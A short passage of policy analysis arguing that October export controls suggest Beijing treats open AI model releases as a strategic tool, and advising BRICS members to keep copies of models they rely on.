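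The October export controls don't fit well with either the official account or Chen's criticism, because a government committed to openness for its own sake would not want the power to stop future releases. They are easier to explain if Beijing sees open models as a tool, which it can keep releasing while they win customers and influence, and hold back when it considers them too valuable or dangerous. A BRICS member that accepts this explanation can still benefit from the offer, provided it saves copies of the models it needs and doesn't count on getting future ones.
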